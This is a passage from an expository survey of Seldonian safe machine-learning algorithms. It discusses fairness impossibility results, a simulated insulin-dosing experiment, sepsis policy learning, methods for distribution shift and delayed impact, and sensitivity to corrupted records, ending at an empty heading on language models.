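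A classifier has to make mistakes to meet the demographic parity limit. If the two groups are the same size, its accuracy can be at most 97.5%. It can still meet all five limits at once. For example, a classifier that overlooks ten of every 60 women who would do well, and makes no other errors, predicts success for 50% of women and 40% of men. It just meets the 80% rule, satisfies the other four limits, and is 95% accurate, but it is arguably unfair to the ten women it overlooks.

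Some conflicts are stricter. Let v be the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and let p be the share of a group that will do well. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different values of p but the same precision and the same false-negative rate, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false-positive errors or identifies none of the students who will do well. For example, if precision is 80% and the false-negative rate is 20% in both groups, the false-positive rate is 30% for the women and about 13% for the men. Predictions of success are then equally reliable for both groups, and the classifier misses the same share of good students in each, but it wrongly predicts success for a larger share of the women who do badly than of the men who do badly.

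This is one of several impossibility results. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) demonstrates similar conflicts between fairness criteria for medical predictions. A RobinHood reviewer also raised the issue, citing work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and asked the researchers to make clear that their algorithm does not remove these limits.

If a user in the 60/40 example asked for a demographic parity gap of at most 0.15 and an accuracy of at least 98%, a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF, as it should for the impossible request in the hiring example. The student experiments did not test this, because they imposed only one fairness definition at a time.

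*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a more general limit on learning algorithms, using its own measure of fairness. The theorem applies to algorithms that return a classifier for every data set. It does not cover an algorithm that can return NSF, but the user gets no classifier when that happens.

### Is the statistic a measure of fairness?

In the reviews that NeurIPS published, the reviewer who cited Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also objected to the researchers' claim that RobinHood returns "fair solutions", because fairness depends partly on how people build a model and the context in which they use it. The objection applies equally to the student experiments. They are good evidence that an algorithm can control a chosen statistic for people like those in the records, but they cannot establish that the statistic captures fairness. Applicants may also differ from the people in the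 records, since only students who enrolled have a GPA, whereas a university would use the predictions on everyone who applied.

The guarantee also applies to the formula exactly as the user writes it, so a safety test would enforce a mistaken formula as reliably as a correct one. The supplement to the RobinHood paper gives a formula for equalized odds that, apparently by misprint, compares the false-positive rate of each group with the *true*-positive rate (1 − FNR) of the other. A perfect classifier has a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 1, so g is 2 − ε and the classifier fails. A classifier that guesses by coin toss has 50% for both rates and passes.

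Even when a fairness constraint is written correctly, an algorithm can narrow the gap between two groups by making the better-off group worse off. Guo and colleagues note that their penalty weights can become large enough to push training towards actively lowering one group's reward. A user who objects to this would need a second constraint, such as a minimum reward for each group.

A gap may also be acceptable in some cases. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend medical algorithms that work better for traditionally disadvantaged patients than for others. These algorithms would be unfair by standard measures, and they would violate a constraint on the absolute gap if the gap was large enough. They would satisfy a one-sided constraint, but only if the user had chosen beforehand which direction of inequality to allow.

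The user must also choose which groups to compare. In its medical test, *RISED* measured how well a model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between groups was 0.031 when the test compared only race, but 0.059 when it also compared sex, age and insurance. With a limit of 0.05, the same model would satisfy a constraint on race alone but break one that covered all four. None of these measures captures what happens to people after the decision. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) constrains those later effects directly.

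## Tests in simulation: insulin doses for type 1 diabetes

The experiments on students, loans and defendants all dealt with unfairness. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues also tested the framework on physical harm, using an algorithm that adjusted the insulin treatment of a simulated person with type 1 diabetes.

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they have to inject it. Injecting too little leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over the years, while injecting too much can make it dangerously low. Severe episodes of low blood sugar can triple a person's risk of dying within five years, and repeated moderate episodes make later ones harder to notice.

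### The task

Before a meal, many people use a bolus calculator, a program that recommends a dose. The one in the experiment uses this formula:

dose = (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR + (current blood sugar − target) / CF

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood sugar, in mg/dL. Both vary from person to person. Suppose someone with a blood sugar of 158 and a target of 108 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5, the dose is 6 + 4 = 10 units. With a CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10, it is about 12 units. For the simulated patient, the first pair of settings was close to ideal, while the second caused frequent low blood sugar.

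A doctor cannot know the best settings in advance, so in the experiment the doctor proposes a range for each number (8.5 to 11 for CR, 10 to 15 for CF), and the calculator draws new settings at random from these ranges every day. After some days or months, the algorithm may replace the starting ranges with one of 27 narrower options, each covering a quarter of the original area. A solution θ is a region of possible settings, and θ₀ is the starting region. Each history H is a minute-by-minute record of one day's blood sugar.

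Undesirable behaviour means more low blood sugar than under the starting region, so the constraint function is the one that compares a new policy with current practice:

g(θ) = E[r′(H)|θ₀] − E[r′(H)|θ]

Here r′ gives each day a score, such as −1 for a bad day and 0 for any other. If 10% of days are bad under the starting region and 8% under the new one, g is −0.10 + 0.08 = −0.02, so the new region is acceptable. The user needs to recognise a bad day from its record but does not need to know which settings make bad days more common.

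Thomas and colleagues used a finer score. For every minute below the target of 108, r′ subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall, so very low readings count for much more than slightly low ones. Minutes above the target carry no penalty. The objective contains the same penalty for low blood sugar, plus a penalty half as large for high blood sugar. An algorithm that maximised only the objective would therefore also be penalised for low blood sugar.

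### Judging a new policy from old records

The algorithm has to evaluate a new policy before the patient uses it, from records of days under the old policy alone. Importance sampling makes this possible by reweighting those records.

Suppose the old policy chooses action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and the new policy would choose each 50% of the time. A typical set of 100 records from the old policy contains 80 A's and 20 B's. Weighting each A by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each B by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 gives both actions a total weight of 50, as they would have under the new policy.

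When a record contains a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply:

w = ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the old one, and aₜ is the action taken in situation sₜ at step t. The probability of a record also depends on how the patient's body responds. The response to a given dose is the same under both policies, so the probabilities of the responses cancel and the method needs no model of the body.

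Multiplication makes the estimate unreliable for long sequences. Ten Bs in a row have a weight of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. That weight is correct, because the old policy would produce such a record about once in ten million times and the new one about once in a thousand. But a realistic data set will probably contain no such record, and if it does, that record will dominate the estimate. A typical record, with eight As and two Bs, has a weight of only 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 ten-decision records from the old policy contain about as much information as 12 from the new policy. With 20 decisions per record, it takes about 7,500 records from the old policy to match one from the new.

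The diabetes experiment avoids this problem because the calculator draws its settings only once a day, so each record has a single weight and there is nothing to multiply. A day has a weight of 4 if its settings fall inside the candidate region and 0 if they fall outside, and the researchers' version of the estimator rescales the 4 to 1. The estimate is then basically an average over the days whose settings fell inside the region, about a quarter of the total. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the method works for long sequences of decisions.

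### High-confidence policy improvement

The method grew out of two 2015 papers by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* showed how to calculate a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected score from old records. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* then used such bounds to choose policies. Its algorithm already has a safety test, and returns No Solution Found (NSF) unless the bound is at least as high as a baseline that the user sets.

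One version caps each weighted score to cope with very large weights. The scores are never negative, so capping can only lower their average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore also a lower bound on the true average.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a small grid puzzle, a standard control problem with a car on a hill, and the choice of online advertisements, using data from a large company. With a δ of 5%, it made no errors on the grid and the advertisements, and erred less than 0.6% of the time on the car problem. The version they tested reused old test records in later rounds, so its strict guarantee held only until the first change of policy. The paper also gave the wrong limit on the risk over k rounds, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected from 2δ to kδ.

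The 2015 algorithm guards only against a fall in the objective, so when the objective combines several goals, it could accept an insulin policy that scores better overall by greatly reducing high blood sugar while making low blood sugar more common. The 2019 algorithm lets the user constrain low blood sugar separately.

The diabetes algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses Student's t-test. It tests all 27 candidate regions on the same records, rather than holding back data to test a single candidate. To account for the repeated testing, it divides δ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the starting region.

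Results from 2015 suggested that the t-test is conservative when used with importance sampling, but this may not be true for harms. The rare extreme values in 2015 were very good scores, so a sample that missed them would underestimate the policy. When harms are measured, the rare extreme values are terrible days, and a policy looks safer than it is if the sample doesn't include them.

### Results over 200 trials

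The researchers used a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. The simulated patient ate three meals a day, of random sizes at random times. For each amount of data, from five days to a year, the researchers ran 200 trials with a δ of 5%. They compared their algorithm with a standard method that used the same estimates but had no safety constraint, and returned the region with the highest estimated objective.

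The standard method often returned a region that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The paper shows the failure rate only as a curve, on an axis that goes up to 40%. The rate fell below 5% with about 75 days of data.

The Seldonian algorithm did not increase low blood sugar in any trial. It sometimes returned a new region after one month, frequently from about 75 days, and always by about five months. In the 2017 version of the experiment, Thomas and colleagues reported that it needed three to six months of data. The safety test caused little delay, because the algorithm began to change the treatment regularly around the time the standard method became reliable.

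Two hundred trials without a failure are strong evidence that the algorithm rarely fails for this simulated patient. If its true failure rate at a given amount of data were above 1.5%, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With only a few days of data, though, the algorithm nearly always returned NSF, so it had few chances to fail.

The standard method failed because blood sugar varies so much from day to day. With little data, the region with the best estimate may just have been tested on lucky days. For this patient and these starting ranges, settings that truly improved the objective also reduced low blood sugar. A heavier penalty would not have solved the problem, because the method sometimes made even its own objective worse. The 2015 algorithm's guarantee would probably have prevented these failures too, so the main experiment did not really need a separate constraint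 on low blood sugar.

The comparison also favours the Seldonian algorithm, because the standard method had to pick a new region after only five days. A sensible doctor would not change a treatment on so little evidence. The experiment shows the value of waiting for enough evidence, but it does not show that the Seldonian algorithm is better than other cautious methods.

The results after one month need some caution because each region then contained only seven or eight days of data. The algorithm could work with so little data partly because it used a second simulated patient with similar responses to predict how each day would go. It then needed the first patient's data only to correct those predictions. The second patient's ideal CR and CF were unsuitable for the first patient, as they would have caused frequent low blood sugar. Without the second patient, the algorithm's results were slightly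 weaker and it sometimes failed, though in well under 5% of trials.

### Other constraints and other simulated patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other constraints, using 32 trials for each.

- **Time with low blood sugar.** This constraint counted the minutes at or below 70 mg/dL, however low the reading. The algorithm met it but needed more data, probably because most minutes scored zero and gave little information.
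- **Time with high blood sugar.** This counted the minutes at or above 180. The algorithm returned NSF in every trial.
- **The objective itself.** This gave the same protection as the 2015 algorithm. The Seldonian algorithm met the constraint, while the standard method sometimes lowered the objective.

The researchers describe the NSF results for high blood sugar as ideal behaviour, because every one of the 27 regions would have either increased high blood sugar or lowered the objective. But the published algorithm never checks whether a region improves the objective. It returns the best region that passes the safety test, even if that region has a lower objective than the starting one. With enough data, a region that reduced high blood sugar by giving too much insulin might have passed. A user who wants to prevent both high and low blood sugar therefore has to constrain both.

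In the original experiment, where the constraint covered only low blood sugar, the algorithm increased the time spent with high blood sugar. When the starting settings were worse, with a CR of 20 to 30 and a CF of 5 to 10, the new settings reduced both high and low blood sugar, and no trial broke the constraint.

The researchers also tested all ten of the simulator's adults with each of the four constraints. They used the same starting ranges for everyone, although these were a poor choice for some. The algorithm's failure rate was well below 5% in every case, while the standard method failed frequently. Each case had only 32 trials, which is too few to measure such a low rate precisely, since even no failures would rule out only rates above about 9%. But the results were consistent across all 40 cases.

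### From the simulator to a patient

A guarantee based on simulated days applies only to the simulator. Real people exercise and fall ill, and their need for insulin changes. One day can also affect the next, but the safety test assumes that days are independent. Thomas and colleagues write that their policies are not meant for clinical use. They recommend further simulations that include physical activity and more realistic delays between an injection and a measured change in blood sugar. A practical calculator would also have to account for insulin still active from earlier injections, which theirs does not.

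Collecting the data creates a risk that δ does not cover. The algorithm can learn about settings only if the patient tries them, and the starting ranges included some that caused frequent low blood sugar. The patient therefore used these settings for weeks or months before the algorithm could remove them. The constraint limits only the harm from the next policy, and only relative to the starting ranges. Under those ranges, the simulated patient spent an average of about 1% of the day, or 15 minutes, at or below 70 mg/dL.

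Because r′ averages harm, a policy could also cause more severe episodes of low blood sugar and still pass, if it spent less time slightly below the target of 108 mg/dL. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall below 108, so an hour at 40 counts the same as about 14 hours at 90. But 40 is dangerously low, while 90 is well above the researchers' threshold of 70 for low blood sugar. This trade-off did not occur in the experiment, where the Seldonian algorithm reduced the time at or below 70 whenever it changed the policy, but it could occur with a different patient.

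A later version of the task, in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, uses a much steeper penalty. It raises the shortfall to the fifth power, so an hour at 40 counts the same as about 770 hours at 90. (The exponent is missing from the printed formula but appears in the code.) This version uses an open-source simulator, a different virtual patient and 2,500 days (nearly seven years) of data. When the algorithm could choose the size of the new region, it shrank the region until it contained only a few days, which happened to be good ones. The developers solved this problem by fixing the region's area at a third of the original.

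### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they have to adjust the doses repeatedly. Because each patient's record contains a sequence of decisions, importance sampling is much harder to use here than in the diabetes experiment.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, developed a method that does not need importance weights. It estimates from the records how patients respond to each treatment, and lets the new policy differ from the doctors' policy mainly where there is plenty of data. For each patient state x, the new policy π must satisfy

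Σₐ e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

Here π_b is the doctors' policy, ε is the total change allowed, and e(x, a) is the uncertainty about treatment a in state x. The uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the treatment appears in the records. Changing the probability of a treatment that doctors used four times therefore uses five times as much of the allowance as the same change for a treatment they used 100 times.

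The new policy must also do at least as well as the doctors' policy on each objective, according to the estimated responses. The user can then choose how to weight the objectives, and a poor choice should not make any of them worse.

The method's high-probability guarantee is very loose. It allows each objective to fall by up to ε × v_max / (1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value of a policy and γ is the discount factor. The experiments used a γ of 0.99, so even at an ε of 0.01, the smallest value in the main tests, the permitted loss equals v_max. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results. On 100 randomly generated grid puzzles, it kept the failure rate below a δ of 10%. A second method, based on importance sampling, also kept the rate below 10% but improved the policy less with the same amount of data.

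Satija and colleagues then used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of doses. One objective gave 100 points if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The other subtracted 10 points each time a policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times for that state in the training data. The researchers estimated the following scores from the records:

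| User's priority | Policy | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Standard method | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Survival only | Importance sampling | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | Standard method | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equally | Multi-objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Both equally | Importance sampling | 86.4 | 2.6 |

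When the user cared only about survival, the standard method doubled the penalty for rare treatments, while both constrained methods kept it at about the doctors' level. The importance-sampling method may have done this by leaving the doctors' policy unchanged, since its score did not vary across ten runs and exactly matches a score the paper reports elsewhere for the doctors. When the user weighted both objectives equally, even the standard method met the constraints. Satija and colleagues say that such weights are usually hard to find.

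The survival scores are hard to believe. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the doctors' score corresponds to about 82% of patients surviving, and the standard method's 97.7 to about 99%. An error in the estimate is much more likely than different doses of the same drugs saving almost everyone. The constrained policy's 86.8 corresponds to about 93%, which is also doubtful. The researchers warn that the estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

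The policies' recommended treatments are more informative. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors. The standard method, trained only on survival, recommended them in 562 of these states, often in large doses. The constrained policy that gave both objectives equal weight recommended them in 93, which is much closer to normal practice, though it is impossible to tell from the records whether the remaining differences would help patients.

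Harm is also harder to define for sepsis than for diabetes. A doctor can easily recognise a day of dangerously low blood sugar, but may not be able to tell whether a particular dose caused a sepsis patient's death. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), a study of an earlier sepsis system called the AI Clinician, reports that safety limits were hard to set because experts disagree about treatment and no good simulator exists. The researchers instead used expert opinion and published work to define four dangerous situations involving too much or too little of either treatment.

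### Clinical use by 2026

There appears to be no published case of a Seldonian algorithm choosing treatment for real patients. The Seldonian Toolkit's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, mentions insulin and sepsis only as possible applications.

Automated insulin systems based on conventional control methods were already in clinical use when Thomas and colleagues published their experiment in 2019. The researchers suggested that a Seldonian algorithm could adjust the settings of such systems for each person. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a different statistical method in adults who inject insulin several times a day.

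A small trial of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies, began in February 2025 and planned to enrol 16 adults, according to Tundra Space's directory entry *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. The trial compares an automated insulin system with and without a component trained by reinforcement learning. The entry does not mention a Seldonian safety test.

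Much of the other work is at an earlier stage. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes a system trained on the records of 5,228 patients. The system's recommendations were comparable to or better than those of senior clinicians. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) describes a system that is still in development.

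## Tests under changed conditions and with faulty data

In the insulin experiments, the simulated patient responded to insulin in the same way during training and treatment. Real patients change over time, as do the populations that apply for jobs, loans and university places. The proof behind the safety test doesn't cover such distribution shift, so a solution that passes the test could later break its limit. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers including Thomas published several methods that relax the assumption that future cases will resemble the training data.

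### When the mix of people changes

In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) study populations in which some groups become more or less common. They assume that the people within each group stay the same on average. Their algorithm, Shifty, needs no data from the new population. The user gives it either the new proportions or a range for each one.

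Suppose a university uses a classifier to predict which applicants will do well, and will accept wrong predictions for at most 20% of them. In the training data, 75% of applicants are under 25 and the rest are older. The classifier is wrong about 12% of the younger applicants and 36% of the older ones, so its overall error rate is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 36% = 18%. If half of next year's applicants are older, the overall error rate will rise to 24%, even though the classifier is as accurate for each age group as before.

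Shifty predicts this rise by giving each old record a weight:

φ(t) = (share of group t in the new population) / (share of group t in the training data)

Here t is the applicant's age group. Each younger applicant gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and each older one gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. The weighted error rate in the old records is 24%. Shifty applies an ordinary confidence bound to the weighted records and returns No Solution Found (NSF) if the bound is over the limit.

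If the user knows only a range, Shifty searches for the mix of groups within that range that gives the highest bound. Suppose the university expects between 25% and 30% of applicants to be older. The worst case is 30%, where the error rate is 19.2%. The classifier still meets the limit, but so narrowly that a t-test would need about 7,200 held-back records to confirm it, compared with about 1,000 if the mix were certain to stay the same. If the range extended to 40%, the worst error rate would be 21.6%, which is above the limit, and Shifty should return NSF however much data it had.

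When a constraint covers only some people, such as women who did not do well, the weights depend on the mix of groups among those people. Shifty estimates this mix from the training data, but it computes its bound as if the estimates were exact. The version that Giguere and colleagues tested also uses Student's t-test, so it is quasi-Seldonian.

### How well Shifty worked

The researchers tested Shifty on the Brazilian student records and on Adult, which contains data on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. With the census data, the classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The fairness constraints compared Black and white people, while the proportions of men and women changed. The researchers created the changes by resampling the data, which let them calculate each classifier's true fairness before and after each change. They ran 25 trials per experiment with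 a δ of 5%.

On the census data, Shifty's failure rate after the change was always below 5%. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the limits on the original population but often broke them on the new one. The result was similar when the researchers gave Shifty only a range of population mixes and tested each classifier on the most unfavourable one.

The comparison with ordinary Seldonian algorithms is the most useful one, because most of the other methods had failed before anything changed. Under the 80% rule, for example, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn returned unfair classifiers in every trial, both before and after the change. Some of these failures were small. RFLearn always broke the demographic parity limit, but after the change it exceeded the limit by an average of only 0.0175.

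Even if there were no failures in 25 trials, that would rule out only true failure rates above about 11%. But the experiments together give stronger evidence for Shifty than any one of them alone, because the results were consistent across different amounts of data and two definitions of fairness.

It is less clear how much accuracy Shifty gives up. The paper's introduction says that with enough data Shifty loses no accuracy compared with methods that do not guarantee fairness, but its results section describes a minor loss. Giguere's dissertation, which reports related experiments on the student records, says that under the 80% rule, protecting against demographic shift reduced accuracy and required more data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) reran the experiments on both data sets for *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Their results supported the fairness guarantee,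 but they could not verify that it came without a loss of accuracy. They used the original code, so a mistake in it could have affected both sets of results. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper.

Shifty's guarantee can fail if the people within a group change. In the university example, suppose 30% of next year's applicants are older, which the user allowed for, but the classifier is now wrong about 45% of these older applicants because they come from different schools. The overall error rate is then 21.9%, which is over the limit. Applicants might also learn what the classifier rewards and change how they prepare.

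Giguere's dissertation also develops algorithms for more general changes. In the student experiments, these algorithms were less accurate and needed more data. For this kind of guarantee, the user has to set a limit on how far the new conditions can differ from the old ones. For example, suppose 5% of next year's cases could be completely unlike the training data. In the worst case, the classifier would be wrong about all of them, so its error rate on the original population would have to be below about 15.8% to keep the overall rate within 20%.

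### When the environment keeps changing

Shifty handles a single change between training and use. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, study environments that change continually, such as a patient whose sensitivity to insulin varies over time. Their algorithm, SPIN, looks for a policy that satisfies

Pr(ρ(a(D), k + j) ≥ ρ(π_safe, k + j)) ≥ 1 − δ

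Here k is the number of episodes (such as days of treatment) so far, ρ(π, i) is the expected score of policy π in episode i, and π_safe is the existing policy. The new policy must do at least as well as the existing one j episodes from now, rather than on average in the past.

Suppose a new treatment would have scored 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 over the past five months, while the current treatment would have scored 7 every month. The new treatment has the better average, 8 compared with 7, so a method that ignores the trend would select it. But if the trend continues, the new treatment will score only 5 next month.

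No algorithm could make useful forecasts if the environment could change in any way. Researchers often assume that the environment's rules change only slightly from one episode to the next, but Chandak and colleagues prove that this is not enough, since small changes can add up over a long sequence of decisions. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the probabilities of what happens after each action change by a total of 0.01. Their formula then allows a policy's expected score to change by up to 99 points from one episode to the next, on a scale from −100 to 100.

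They instead assume that the expected score of every policy follows a smooth curve over time, made by adding together a fixed set of simpler curves, such as waves of different lengths. Actual scores can vary randomly around this curve, but the variation must be independent between episodes. A patient who falls ill for a week could violate this condition, because several bad days would come in a row.

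SPIN works as follows:

1. It reweights the records of each past episode to estimate how the candidate policy would have scored in that episode.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve into the future.
3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast with a method called the wild bootstrap. The fitted curve misses each past estimate by some amount. The software randomly reverses the signs of some of these errors to create an artificial history, fits a new curve to it, and repeats this hundreds of times.
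4. It does the same for the existing policy, and switches only if the lower bound on the candidate's future score is above the upper bound on the existing policy's.

SPIN is quasi-Seldonian because the bounds become exact only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and because it reuses its test data in later rounds.

### Slow changes can be more dangerous

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated shop where the customer's interests followed a seasonal cycle, and on a simulated diabetes patient whose body alternated gradually between two known states. They compared SPIN with an earlier Seldonian algorithm that assumes nothing changes. In the shop, they also tested a version that forecast the changes but had no safety test. For each algorithm and speed of change, they tried 1,000 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each in the shop and one in the diabetes simulation.

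The following table shows how often each algorithm used a policy worse than the existing one in the shop. The target was at most 5%.

| Algorithm | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN was much safer than the alternatives, but it exceeded the target at the two higher speeds. With 10,000 runs at each speed, chance is unlikely to explain this. The researchers included settings in which SPIN's curves were too simple to fit the real trend, because users will rarely know the right shape. The excess may be partly due to this poor fit, along with the approximate bounds and the reused test data.

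The algorithm that did not account for change failed most often when the shop changed slowly. Faster changes made its estimates vary more, which widened its confidence bounds, so it usually kept the existing policy. With slow changes, the bounds were narrow enough for a new policy to pass, although they were based on conditions that no longer held. The failure rate presumably falls again for changes much slower than those in the experiment, since the algorithm never failed when nothing changed.

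Safety also reduced SPIN's gains when conditions were stable. It improved on the existing policy by 0.62 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.85 for the algorithm that assumed no change. Once the shop began to change, SPIN improved more than the other algorithm, by 0.28 against 0.12 when the changes were slow. In the diabetes simulation, the two algorithms improved the treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%. The simulation was a harder test because the patient's scores did not exactly follow the kind of curve that SPIN assumes.

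SPIN is unsuitable for sudden changes, such as damage to a robot or an upgrade to its sensors. It also requires that the policy's own actions do not cause the changes, which would exclude a treatment that gradually alters how a patient responds to it. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, noted how heavily the method relies on performance changing smoothly. Users can test how well a curve fits past scores before relying on it, though a good fit would not rule out a sudden change later. In a blog post about the work, Chandak leaves open whether such tests could be used to choose a suitable curve automatically or to warn the user that none fits.

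Keeping the existing policy can do harm, as can returning NSF. In a changing environment, an insulin dose that suited a patient in January may be dangerous by June. A user who needs protection from this would have to set an absolute limit on harm and arrange another fallback, such as a review by a doctor.

### When a fair decision does harm later

Decisions can also change the conditions under which later ones are made. Most fairness definitions, including the five in the student experiments, are based only on predictions and the facts they are meant to predict, so they don't measure what happens to people afterwards.

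Suppose a bank approves 50 of every 100 applicants from group A but only 30 of every 100 from group B. To equalise the rates, it approves 20 more people from group B. Twelve of them repay and gain $1,000 each in savings, while eight default and lose $3,000 each. Group B loses $12,000 overall, even though the requirement of equal approval rates was meant to protect it.

Earlier methods for preventing this kind of harm required a formula for how each decision affects people later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* introduces an algorithm, ELF, that instead learns from records of what happened after past decisions. Its basic constraint function is

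g(θ) = τ − E[I | group]

where I is a measure of how people fare later, such as their savings rate two years after applying, and τ is the lowest acceptable average. The bank could set τ to the average under its existing classifier, so that a new one must not leave the group worse off.

ELF needs the following information about each person in the records:

- the facts that the classifier used and the person's group;
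- the true answer that the classifier was trying to predict, such as whether the person repaid;
- the existing classifier's prediction, and how likely it was to make that prediction;
- the later outcome, I.

The bank would find some of this hard to provide. It could measure the later savings of people it rejected, but not whether they would have repaid. ELF reweights old outcomes as RobinHood does, so the existing classifier must also have had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make. The researchers note that many classifiers give every answer a nonzero probability, but this helps only if the bank made some decisions at random according to those probabilities. A bank that rejected everyone below a fixed score has no records of what happens when such people get loans.

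ELF also assumes that the effect of a prediction on a person does not depend on which classifier made it. This could fail if the effect also depends on decisions about other people. For example, a loan might help a shopkeeper less if the new classifier also approves loans for all the competing shops nearby.

### The foster-care experiment

The researchers tested ELF on US data about young people leaving foster care. The classifiers predicted whether a person would have a full-time job, and these predictions might affect who received financial help. The constraints required that neither Black nor white youth fare worse than under an existing classifier, with a δ of 10% for each group.

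In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a classifier that broke either constraint. It returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, but returned one in 91% of trials with 4,096. Its accuracy with 1,000 records was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, and the gap narrowed with more data. The other methods, including quasi-Seldonian algorithms with ordinary fairness constraints, always broke the constraint for Black youth when they returned a classifier.

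The personal data were real, but the later outcomes were not. The researchers calculated each outcome from a formula:

I = α × (prediction) + (1 − α) × (random number)

The prediction is 1 for a job and 0 for no job, and the random number has a different average for each race. In the main experiment, α was 0.9. The random number's average doesn't depend on the classifier, so a classifier can change a group's average outcome only through its predictions. The constraint therefore in effect requires a classifier to predict jobs for at least as large a share of each group as the existing classifier did. A classifier that predicted a job for everyone would easily meet this constraint, though the researchers also required an accuracy of at least 75%.

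The experiment is good evidence that ELF can enforce a limit on an outcome it has to estimate from past decisions, but it doesn't show whether ELF would improve the lives of people leaving care. The other methods failed, which is unsurprising because they were not given the constraint.

As α approached zero, predictions had less influence on outcomes, and ELF returned NSF more often because random variation hid their effect. Its accuracy also fell from 90% to 84%. Many real decisions probably have only a small effect on someone's finances two years later, so users may need much more data than the main experiment suggests.

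### Each method needs a new assumption

These methods remove one assumption by asking the user to supply or check another.

| Method | What can change | What the user must supply | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifty | Proportions of groups | New proportions, or a range for each | People within each group stay the same |
| Giguere's general method | Conditions more broadly | A limit on the size of the change | The real change stays within the limit |
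| SPIN | How well policies work over time | A suitable family of curves | Performance changes smoothly, and not because of the policy |
| ELF | People's later circumstances, as a result of decisions | A measure and records of later outcomes | Decisions affect people as they did in the records |

Conformal Policy Control follows the same pattern. It adjusts for changes that the new policy causes but assumes that the mix of cases stays the same.

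Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. A university can count its older applicants before making any predictions, and stop using the classifier if their share is outside the range. But it has to wait for their grades to find out whether the classifier has become less accurate for them. A bank using ELF might wait two years. By then the economy may have changed, and the researchers acknowledge that this delay can make it unreasonable to assume a stable world. They leave guarantees for changing conditions to future work.

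The value of δ does not include the risk that an assumption is false. If a university sets δ to 5% but there is a 10% chance that the mix of applicants will fall outside the range it assumed, the total risk of an unacceptable classifier could be as high as 15%. The university has to estimate that 10% from what it knows about future applicants, because it can't be calculated from the training data.

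### Faulty records

All these methods also rely on accurate records. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found that some Seldonian reinforcement-learning methods were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records, and proposed a more robust method.

In its published meta-review of that paper, a summary of the reviewers' judgement, NeurIPS recommended acceptance but suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical safety guarantee does not replace the safety requirements of a particular field. An algorithm for treating diabetes would still need medical oversight. A doctor could set a maximum insulin dose that applies whatever the algorithm has learned from its records.

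## Experiments with language models

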